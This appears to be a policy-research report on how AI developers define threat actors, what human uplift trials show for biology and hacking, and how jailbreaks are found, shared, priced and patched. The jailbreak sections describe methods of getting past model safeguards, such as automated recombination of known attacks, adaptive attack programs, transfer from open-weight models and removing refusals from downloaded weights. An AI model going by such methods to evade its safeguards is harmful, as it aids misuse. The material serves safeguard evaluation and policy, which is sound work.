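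The higher thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic both concern new kinds of biological or chemical weapon, but they differ in whether the attacker already has the expertise. OpenAI's covers a model that can enable an expert, a term OpenAI does not define, to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also covers a model that could complete the whole process by itself when connected to laboratory equipment. Anthropic's covers a model that a well-resourced team could use in place of a world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic thinks there are perhaps hundreds of such specialists. An uplift trial for OpenAI's threshold would therefore need top specialists as participants, while one for Anthropic's would need capable scientists who are not top specialists.

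Anthropic also gives an example of a "well-resourced" programme, one with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from leading universities, which is precise enough to guide recruitment. Magic's description, an undergraduate with $1 million to spend on computing, is even more precise, but such a person is unlikely to exist.

Google DeepMind has two warning levels for CBRN weapons, which differ in the severity of harm but both concern low to medium resourced actors. The upper level is for attacks that would cause severe harm. The lower one, added in April 2026, is for attacks that would cause significant harm and is meant to catch less extreme risks sooner, as Flynn, King and Dragan explain in an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Using the same type of attacker should make results at the two levels comparable, but neither level covers the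 stronger attackers who matter most when a model's weights are public.

OpenAI does roughly the opposite. The *Preparedness Framework* covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The document for regulators also covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI uses the same wording about novices in both. Killing 50 people generally takes less skill, money and organisation than killing thousands, so more novices could probably do it, but the shared wording hides this difference.

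Companies also choose which attackers their safeguards should stop. Anthropic recommends that at its lower weapons threshold, a developer be able to argue that individuals and fairly small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the company's products or steal the weights. At the higher threshold, even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. For models that could automate AI research, the attackers to consider also include teams backed by leading states and the developer's own employees, including its chief executive. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to meeting them unilaterally.

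### Attackers that change between versions

A company can also change which attacker it tests for. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold about help to moderately resourced state programmes. Zhang notes that in February 2026 the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would give such help. By April the policy gave the example of "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and in May Anthropic revised the threshold again to fit its threat model better. Each change may have been made for good reasons, but the current threshold concerns a team that lacks a world-leading specialist. The Opus 4.6 finding does not establish whether the model could help such a team, and it is hard to compare with results for later models.

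Zhang proposes that companies publish profiles with all six attributes in their safety policies and explain with each release how their tests fit those profiles. An outside body would check this and keep a dated public register. The proposal follows a practice in medical and economic research, where investigators write down their analysis plan before they see the data.

Zhang argues that companies can share a vocabulary for attackers without having to worry about the same ones, and that doing so would make their disagreements visible. Zhang gives the example of agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social record. Correlations between six agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, partly because each agency had chosen different things to rate, and researchers had to build a common scheme afterwards to compare them.

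A register would make it harder for a company to change the attacker after seeing the results. It would do less to stop a company from picking a weak attacker at the start, because a complete six-part profile of an incompetent criminal would still pass the check. The outside body would also need to judge whether the chosen profiles include the people most likely to cause harm.

### Measuring the task instead of the attacker

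Most companies describe attackers less clearly for hacking than for weapons. Zhang found no description of a hacker in either Anthropic policy in the survey, although Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview that same month because of its hacking ability. Google DeepMind mentions well-resourced state actors only as possible thieves of the weights.

Some companies use the difficulty of the work as a stand-in for the attacker's skill. One of Meta's criteria is whether a model can find things that would take expert teams at least a month on average, and do so at much lower cost or in much less time. A model meets OpenAI's higher hacking threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

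OpenAI applied that threshold, which mentions no user, in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the threshold. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

Leaving out the user makes some sense for hacking, because if a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, the user needs only the intent and the money. In biology, somebody usually has to work in a laboratory, and their skill limits what they can do. The part of OpenAI's weapons threshold about laboratory equipment also leaves out the user, because it covers a model that can do that work itself.

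Task difficulty is also easier to measure, because testers can time human experts on a set of tasks and then run the model on the same tasks, without having to find people who resemble criminals. But a model that does a month of expert work may still need an expert to set it up, notice its mistakes and decide what to do with the results. A high score would then mean a large gain for experts and perhaps none for novices. Time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a tedious task can take a month and need little skill.

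OpenAI's lower hacking threshold shows how much specifying the user can change a test. In the company's own policy, a model meets the threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. The document for regulators is nearly identical, but the model must give substantial help "to small organizations" by removing those bottlenecks. A model that was useful only to a large criminal enterprise with its own specialists could meet the policy's threshold but not the one in the document for regulators. Neither document gives a number for "small".

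### People between the tiers

OpenAI's lower weapons threshold covers novices who make known threats, and its higher one covers experts who develop new threats, which leaves out trained people who make known ones. Zhang's lone microbiologist has more than a basic background and may settle for a known agent. A model that helps this person but can't yet get a novice as far has crossed neither threshold. OpenAI's document for regulators even places a model that "lowers barriers to experts" in its lowest tier.

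Anthropic's thresholds have a similar gap between people with basic technical backgrounds and a team with millions of dollars that wants a novel weapon. Microsoft's list comes closer to filling it, because it includes people with PhD-level education in a related field who need not be leading specialists.

OpenAI and Anthropic could answer that someone with graduate training can already do much of this without AI, so the model adds little. They could also point out that novices far outnumber trained microbiologists, and that safeguards introduced for novices then apply to everyone. The second argument is fair once a model has crossed the novice threshold, but an improving model will probably become useful to partly trained people before then, because they need less help. A novice threshold would then bring in safeguards after the model had already begun to help this smaller, more capable group.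 The provider can correct this later for a hosted model, but not for published weights.

Unclear tiers also make it hard to check whether a test was realistic. Zhang points out that several companies promise realism. Microsoft wants its testers' efforts to reflect the resources of real actors, Meta wants competent adversaries suited to how a model is released, and OpenAI adapts its elicitation to the access it expects users to have. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies keep these promises without knowing whose resources and skills each one had in mind.

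### Do attackers in higher tiers succeed more often?

There is some evidence for single attributes. Zhang cites Asal and Rethemeyer's 2008 study, which linked the size and connections of terrorist organisations to how many people they killed. The history of weapons programmes suggests that practical knowledge matters, and the UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that spending on the model does too.

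Money alone is a rather poor predictor of how much harm an attacker will do. Zhang puts the cost of the September 11 attacks at roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, in the middle money tier. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme, which puts it in the top tier, but its 1995 attack killed far fewer people. The comparison is imperfect because the weapons were different. Still, ranking the two groups by budget would have given the wrong order for deaths, and the cult's difficulties fit Zhang's claim that no single attribute should determine the risk.

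Zhang does not test whether people with higher scores get further with a model's help, and the company policies give no such evidence for their categories either. Past attacks provide little evidence because there have been few with biological or chemical weapons and hardly any that involved AI. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the company's estimates of harm from CBRN scenarios as "highly uncertain" for lack of historical and empirical data. The company uses these estimates mainly to decide which scenarios to look at first.

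Researchers could still test part of the idea by giving people from different tiers the same harmless task, with and without the same model, and checking whether the tiers predict who finishes. If domain knowledge predicted success much better than skill with AI, for example, a developer could save effort by combining some of the technical tiers. Until someone runs such a study, tiers are a reasonable way to describe whom a test is for but weak evidence of how likely an attack is.

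### Why developers of open weights said least

Zhang found that the companies with the most detailed descriptions of attackers mostly sell closed models. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two large Chinese developers of open-weight models, had largely not taken part, and neither is among METR's twelve. A company can release weights and still describe attackers, as OpenAI has done. But many of the developers least able to address misuse after a release had published the least about who might misuse their models.

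Zhang's only explanation for this is that competition and geopolitics discourage any one developer from holding back. Part of the reason may be that the policies are conditional. If a model can help a certain attacker, the company will add certain safeguards. A closed developer can add filters, identity checks and monitoring, but an open-weight developer gives these up, so naming an attacker could amount to a promise not to publish the model.

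Open-weight developers also learn less about who misuses their models, because they can't watch people use them. A company with millions of accounts can base its profiles partly on those it has banned. Companies also disclose some information because the law requires it. For example, OpenAI included "small organizations" in a hacking threshold in the document it wrote for regulators, but not in its own policy.

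After the GLM-5.3 release, Z.AI described attackers too, in the framework it published with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. There Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of actor:

- Ordinary users do not change the weights. They rely on existing software, published jailbreaks and other ready-made ways round safeguards.
- Skilled developers use a single powerful machine and public tools for fine-tuning or editing a model.
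- Professional teams have the engineers to retrain a whole model, build agents around it and optimise the complete system.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a team that develops models.

Tse and colleagues rank people who fine-tune models lower than Zhang does. Zhang calls anyone who can change weights directly an expert, the second-highest of five tiers. For Tse and colleagues, a person who fine-tunes a model with public tools on one machine is a skilled developer, the second-lowest of four types. They also set a higher bar for "well-resourced" than Anthropic's policy does, where a few million dollars and some recent PhDs are enough. Few teams of that size could match a company that trains frontier models.

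Tse and colleagues care more about how the four types interact than about any one of them, because ordinary users can run copies that professional teams have stripped of safeguards. A release also reaches all four types at once and can't exclude any of them, which is one reason Tse and colleagues suggest lower capability thresholds for open weights.

The four types describe users' skill with AI and their resources for using it, but not their knowledge of the harmful field. Zhang's microbiologist, who has hardly used anything but consumer apps, would count as an ordinary user, and so would someone who has never been in a laboratory. The framework also gives no team sizes, budgets or time limits. A developer could use the types to decide how much fine-tuning to include in a test, but would need another scheme to choose participants for a biology trial.

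## How much do novices and experts gain from a model?

Most human uplift trials recruit people with little training in biology, because companies' lower weapons thresholds mostly concern novices. The early trials, including two that Gupta and colleagues list, found little uplift. RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with the internet alone and some with a 2023 language model as well, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. In 2024, OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of 50 experts and 50 students, and found at most a mild gain that was not statistically significant.

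Models then improved quickly. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a researcher's post for METR (2026). This doesn't show that o3 would let a novice do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Two later trials tested novices using models from mid-2025, one on laboratory work and the other on written and coding tasks, and got very different results.

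### Novices in a laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. About 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological sciences, so many knew some biology but had hardly worked at a bench. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

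The tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Of the 153 participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The models ran without safety classifiers, though they presumably kept their trained refusals.

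Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core tasks. This is weak evidence that the models didn't help, because so few people finished in either group. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

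The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had also expected more, at 12% without models and 27% with them. The forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expected other obstacles to offset much of the gain.

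The trial's other results mostly favour the models. In cell culture, 69% of people with models succeeded, against 55% without (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A pooled analysis estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis because completion rates were low, so it is suggestive at best. It does make it unlikely that these models have a very large effect on novices' bench work.

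Tacit knowledge is probably part of the reason. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and keeping a sample sterile or recognising healthy cells is easier to learn from a video than from text. Four in ten people with models never uploaded an image to one. But tacit knowledge was less of a barrier in cell culture than the researchers had expected. People traditionally learn this skill from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it without one.

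Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first orders for materials sooner, but their orders were correct about as often as everyone else's. Many of them probably couldn't tell when a model's answer was wrong.

A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together, which the trial left out. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and use a newer model.

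### Novices on written and coding tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on biology tasks that need only a computer. (This Zhang is not the author of the attacker taxonomy.) The team came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies and tests AI training data, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Ten participants, mostly from subjects such as English, sociology and film, answered many written questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. They typically did one long task each, either with or without models. Time limits ran from an hour and a half for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task.

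Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with a model, which is between three and four times as high. This is a large effect, but novices with models still got most answers wrong. The paper's headline and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* both describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), not a ratio of accuracies.

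The gain varied a lot by task. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, scores rose from 10% to 41%. On a long virology design task, people with models scored 53% and people without them scored 58%, which was not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. If so, a model may help novices largely by finding the right source, and help them less when they already have it.

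Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. The comparison doesn't show how these novices would do against experts with the same time or the same models.

### Why the results differ

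Both trials offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models explains little of the difference. Lack of time doesn't explain the weak laboratory result either, since those participants had 156 hours.

The laboratory work differed from the written questions because a novice had to carry out each answer and then get the next step right too. Suppose a process has ten steps and allows one attempt at each. A novice whose chance of success at each step rises from 20% to 50% still has only about a one in a thousand chance of finishing. Real laboratory work allows retries, which improve these odds, but a large gain per question can still disappear by the end of a process. The laboratory results fit this, since people with models got further through the steps but did not finish more often.

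CSIS describes another study of written work, in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet.

However, the Amazon trial was also entirely written work, and it found no material uplift in biology. Participants planned a whole attack, from getting materials to releasing the weapon. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if a score rose significantly and by at least a tenth of its scale. The score had to rise this much both for people who wrote their plan with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. A modest gain could easily miss this standard. Only the radiological scenario met it, but experts rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level in every domain, from 19% of the sample in biology to 69% in chemistry.

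Novices therefore seem to gain most on narrow questions with a known answer and less on open-ended planning, where they have to work out what to ask. A small trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is consistent with this. The company Reflection gave 20 people without a science background five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Reflection's open-weight model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model. Beam had scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the highest of 13 open-weight models and about twice the expert benchmark of 31%. Yet nine of the ten Beam users scored zero on the plan, as did eight of the ten Kimi K3 users.

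One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Reflection treats this person as an outlier and concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The zeros support that conclusion for most participants. But nobody worked without a model, so the trial can't show whether the person who scored 56 would have done as well without Kimi K3. An average or median is also a poor guide to misuse, because one capable attacker is enough to cause harm.

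### When the model does better alone

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models without a human user. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the scores were 61% and 42%. These novices would often have done better by pasting in the question and copying the answer.

When this happens, the user's skill at elicitation limits the score rather than the model's knowledge. Participants could choose a weaker model, ask about only part of the problem or reject a correct answer. More than 80% tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. Part of the gap also arises because novices used a mixture of models but were compared with the single best one. On the pathogen test, novices with models did about as well as the average model alone.

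The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, where novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants had found the exact questions online, so this is weak evidence that people improve on the models' answers.

In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Hong and colleagues suggest that good use may need more prompting skill than a four-hour course provides. A novice can avoid needing that skill by letting the model do the task. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents that used software tools and worked through many steps themselves. Every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks, which combined biology with programming. For digital work like this, a test of the model alone may predict a novice's results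 better than a trial in which novices write all the prompts.

Agents can also take over some hands-on lab work. In three experiments, Liu and colleagues ran scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Using such a robot reduces the manual skill a person needs for that step, but they still need the robot, the materials and a way to do what the robot can't.

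### What participants said about safeguards

The Scale AI paper reports that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. This figure may overstate how easy it was, because AI annotators derived it from participants' free-text notes, and the suggested questions for those notes didn't mention safeguards. Someone who met several refusals but didn't write about them would count as having had no difficulty. The annotators also applied the label "LLM refusal" to 25% of people with models and 22% of the control group, who had no models, so either the coding was unreliable or the label covered more than refusals.

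Many of the questions were also unlikely to trigger refusals. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, leaves out explicitly hazardous material. But on the long virology task, which concerned building a novel biological agent, two of the four models tested without human users refused most or all of the prompts.

The finding is reasonable evidence that safeguards in mid-2025 rarely hindered people asking technical questions with both harmless and harmful uses, but weak evidence about how they affect someone who openly asks for help with an attack. It also predates the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.

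### What experts gain

Far fewer trials have tested experts. Besides OpenAI's trial, Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, which found no significant uplift from Claude 3. Both trials used models that are now long out of date.

Anthropic's more recent evidence is in its system cards, which report its tests of each model. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview lists expert red-teaming and two uplift trials. In one trial, on writing a virology protocol, scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's evaluations. People helped by Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

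That is a clear improvement between two models, but a protocol with four critical failures would probably not work as written. Someone who could find and correct the errors would get much more from it than someone who followed it literally.

For chemical weapons, Anthropic used two expert red-teamers, too few to show how often the model would help a specialist or how much time it would save. For the later Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still placed Mythos 5 below its threshold for novel weapons, though with less confidence than for earlier models. This is an overall judgement with no figure for the uplift.

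*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* separates experts in the relevant field from experts in neighbouring ones. Those in the relevant field already have the basic competence, so they mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Those in neighbouring fields may use a model to work in a field they don't know, and they could be especially important for misuse. A plant biologist, for example, already has years of bench practice and may mainly lack the kind of written knowledge a model can supply. Neither of the large trials of mid-2025 models included such people.

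### A comparison of skill levels in hacking

Hacking needs no laboratory, so a model's own ability should carry over to novices more directly, but there is very little evidence from human participants. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), one systems engineer with no hacking experience used an AI agent on five capture-the-flag challenges, practice exercises in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. She solved four. The study compares her with entrants in a hacking contest, grouped by skill. On one of the challenges she solved, two of the four beginners and all 14 of the more skilled entrants had also succeeded.

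This suggests that an agent can bring a technically trained beginner up to the level of intermediate players on some exercises. But the study had only one participant, she never tried the challenges without AI, and an engineer is hardly a typical novice. Practice challenges also have a known solution, and nobody is defending the system. The study can't show whether an experienced hacker would have gained more or less from the same agent.

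### Do novices or experts gain more?

Novices have more to learn than experts, so a model can teach them more. The Scale AI trial supports this for written questions, where novices started near 5% and had plenty of room to improve. There are also far more novices than experts, so even a small gain for each could add up to a larger risk.

The argument for experts is that they know what to ask, can recognise a wrong answer and can do the physical work. The laboratory trial supports parts of this. Novices with models couldn't reliably correct the models' mistakes in assembling DNA, and both groups relied on videos for practical technique. In an example CSIS gives of what experts can do with AI, researchers used specialised models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300 of them, and found 16 that worked. The work had no comparison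 group, so it doesn't measure uplift, but a novice could not have done most of the steps that the models didn't do.

A direct comparison would give novices and experts the same tasks and the same model. OpenAI's 2024 trial gave both groups the same tasks, but the students had the standard GPT-4 while the experts had a research version without refusals. Hong and colleagues found no significant effect of prior biology experience on how much the models helped with cell culture. However, everyone in that trial was close to a beginner, so it could not have shown much about experts.

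How much each group gains probably depends on what counts as a gain. In the ten-step example, the novice went from almost no chance of finishing to one in a thousand. An expert whose chance at each step rises from 90% to 95% would go from about a 35% chance of finishing to 60%. The novice gains more at every step, and their chance of finishing grows enormously in relative terms, but the expert's rises by far more percentage points. For written answers, the trials support the view that novices gain a lot. For completed laboratory work, trained people seem more likely to gain most, but this is inferred from the kinds of mistakes novices made, not from a measured difference between the groups.

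### What the trials support for each access mode

None of the four trials in the table compared access modes. How far each result applies to a given access mode depends on how the participants used the models and which protections were on.

| Trial | Consumer app | API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial, 153 novices | Probably overstates the models' help, because the classifiers were off | Covers people who write prompts by hand, not those who build tools | Covers novices using a hosted model of mid-2025 ability |
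| Scale AI trial, 57 novices | Good match for people asking technical questions with ordinary safeguards on | May understate what programmers get, since models often did better alone | May understate the gain if refusals blocked useful answers |
| Amazon trial, 527 non-experts | Covers planning with the model as it was before Amazon's later safeguards | The same, for people who write prompts by hand | Does not cover people who could retrain the model |
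| Beam trial, 20 novices | Little, since an app could add filters and tools | Covers novices who use a hosted, unmodified copy | Covers novices with an unmodified copy, but not altered copies |

The laboratory trial also matches vetted access fairly well because its classifiers were off, although its participants were novices rather than the professionals who usually get vetted access.

The Beam trial used an unmodified copy of the model. This matters because Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests in a test, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. Some of the difference between the two groups may come from refusals, which a user with the weights could remove. Reflection counts the lower scores as a slight safety advantage for Beam. That is fair for people who use Beam as released, but may not hold for people who use an altered copy.

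The Scale AI result has become more relevant to open weights since the trial. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the mid-2025 models scored 41% on average when working alone. All 13 open-weight models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* scored 48% to 61% on a 2026 version of the test. The questions may differ between versions, but people can probably now get at least as much help with such questions from models they can download, which they can use without an account and which no provider can cut off.

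## Do jailbreaks found by experts reach ordinary users?

A novice whose request is refused can look for a jailbreak that someone else has found. Suppose an expert needs seven hours to find one and a novice needs ten minutes to copy it. The result of a safeguard test would be seven hours if the test stands for the expert and ten minutes if it stands for the novice.

Both results are correct, but the seven-hour search has to happen only once. After that, anyone who gets hold of the jailbreak needs ten minutes. The difficulty of finding it therefore protects against novices only until someone shares it.

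Universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests to the same model, are the most serious. Someone planning a biological attack would have many questions, so a jailbreak that gets an answer to only one of them would be of little use.

### From discovery to repair

A jailbreak's career has five steps, and each takes a measurable time:

- Discovery: the hours or money someone spends to find a jailbreak that works.
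- Publication or sale: the days from discovery until other people can get it.
- Copying: the time an unskilled user then needs to get it working.
- Detection: the days from discovery until the provider knows about it.
- Repair: the days from detection until a fix protects every user.

Novices can use a jailbreak from the time they get a published copy working until the provider fixes it. Suppose the finder keeps it private for 20 days before publishing it, and a novice then needs a day to get it working. If the provider notices it on day 25 and takes two days to fix it, novices can use it for six days. If the finder instead reports it on day one and the provider fixes it within a week, novices never get to use it. The finder could have taken seven hours to discover the jailbreak in both cases, so discovery time alone can't predict how long novices will be able to use it.

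How much six days matters depends on the harm. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk low. They assume that a novice, meaning someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, needs more than two weeks of work to have any chance of causing large-scale harm. In their simulation, risk takes three months to pass the developer's limit after a universal jailbreak suddenly appears, so a developer that responds within a month is in time. The three months come from example settings in what they call a toy model. They acknowledge that the argument is hard to make when a few requests can do serious damage, which seems more likely in hacking than in biology.

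Their model also shows how a shared jailbreak weakens a safeguard. Let *r* be the number of harmful requests a novice needs answered, *Q* the number they make per day, and *E(r)* the total days they spend getting past the safeguards for those requests. A novice who would reach a given chance of success after *r/Q* days without safeguards needs *r/Q + E(r)* days with them. For example, a novice who needs 60 answers at two a day would take 30 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the total is 70, and many people would give up before then. Once a universal jailbreak is on a forum, *E(r)* falls to minutes and the total returns to about 30 days.

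The access mode changes almost every step.

| Step | Consumer app | API | Open weights on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Mostly by hand, where the provider can watch | By script, where the provider can watch | By script, unobserved |
| Copying | Paste a text | Paste a text, run a shared script or pay for a service built on the API | Paste a text, or download a copy without refusals |
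| Detection | From users' traffic, reports and forums | The same, but a reseller's customers may look like one account | From reports and forums only |
| Repair | Reaches every user | Reaches every user | Reaches only people who install a new version |

Exposure to a jailbreak in an app or API ends when the provider's fix works, but it has no fixed end for weights on people's own machines because, as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out, the developer can't patch them. Jailbreaks are also found faster in open-weight models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, says these models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

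Open weights can also help people attack closed models. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and then got to work on frontier systems. An attacker who searches this way doesn't appear in the closed provider's logs until they have a working jailbreak, so the provider has less time to notice them.

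### How long experts need

In its best-known comparison, UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse on two systems released six months apart. Its testers found a universal jailbreak for the first in 10 minutes, but needed more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. They broke the first with an attack that was already public and had to develop a new one for the second. The ratio therefore compares something closer to the time needed to copy an attack with the time needed to discover one. The safeguards did improve, since the known attack evidently no longer worked, but the result doesn't show that a novice would need 40 times as long to break the second system once the new attack was public.

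Davies calls hours "a pretty rough metric", and the time needed depends heavily on the topic and the company. On one model, the team needed about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. A single figure for a model's safeguards can therefore mislead, and companies have an incentive to quote the figure for the topic they defend best.

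Expert testers have bypassed the hacking safeguards on OpenAI's models fairly quickly. According to The Decoder, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for the later GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

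Claude Fable 5 held up better. Before its launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its hacking abilities. That was still the case on 30 June 2026. But a model with hundreds of millions of users is exposed to many more people than take part in any test. If a jailbreak takes 1,000 hours of skilled searching, 200 hobbyists who each spend five hours a week could find it in a week if they didn't repeat each other's work.

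Counting expert hours also leaves out the work that software does. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes UK AISI testers using a custom program to send thousands of automated prompts to a system that has refused their requests. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers also automate the search. According to Forkast, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or about 80 years on a single processor, to look for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. An attacker with a good program might need to put in very little time, so a test that reports only human hours can make the attack look harder than it is.

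### Measuring the cost in dollars

The non-profit FAR.AI uses money as its measure instead. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it split known jailbreaks into their basic parts, built a toolkit that recombines those parts automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

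Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 cost $58 for every field tested, and $24 for hacking alone. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000. Some parts of the successful jailbreaks came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about 15 minutes.

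FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol seems to conflict with UK AISI's success against GPT-5.6 within hours. Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI had fixed the reported attacks before FAR.AI's test. The tests also represent different attackers, since FAR.AI's headline figures assume a low-effort attacker who recombines known attacks, while UK AISI's team invents new ones. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

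The $14,000 is also the cost of finding the jailbreak, and people can share that cost. A finder who sold the jailbreak to 1,000 customers would recover the money by charging each of them $14. FAR.AI warns that its figures aren't market prices.

A third automated test shows why copying alone may no longer be enough against the best-defended models. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, Franco (2026) tested both models with 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. The models stopped nearly all the attacks that only disguised a request in a fixed way, but attacks that adapted to their replies did better. The campaign produced 702 harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,620 from Opus 4.8. No human expert took part. Three AI judges decided by majority vote which answers were harmful, so the figures don't measure whether the answers were accurate enough to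 use. The hundreds of separate successes also don't amount to a universal jailbreak. However, they suggest that a novice would now gain more from using someone else's attack program than from copying a prompt from a forum.

### How jailbreaks spread

Early jailbreaks spread publicly online, and Shen and colleagues collected many of them for their study *Do Anything Now*. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) combined that collection with archived pages from JailbreakChat, a website where users uploaded jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. Their dataset covers February to December 2023 and has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. To imitate real traffic, they sampled the website's jailbreaks in proportion to the votes each received.

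Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. In a stricter test that allowed fewer false alarms, weekly retraining cut misses from 4% to 0.3%. The jailbreaks people shared in 2023 therefore changed slowly enough for a provider to keep up with weekly updates. But votes are only a rough measure of use, and they assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector.

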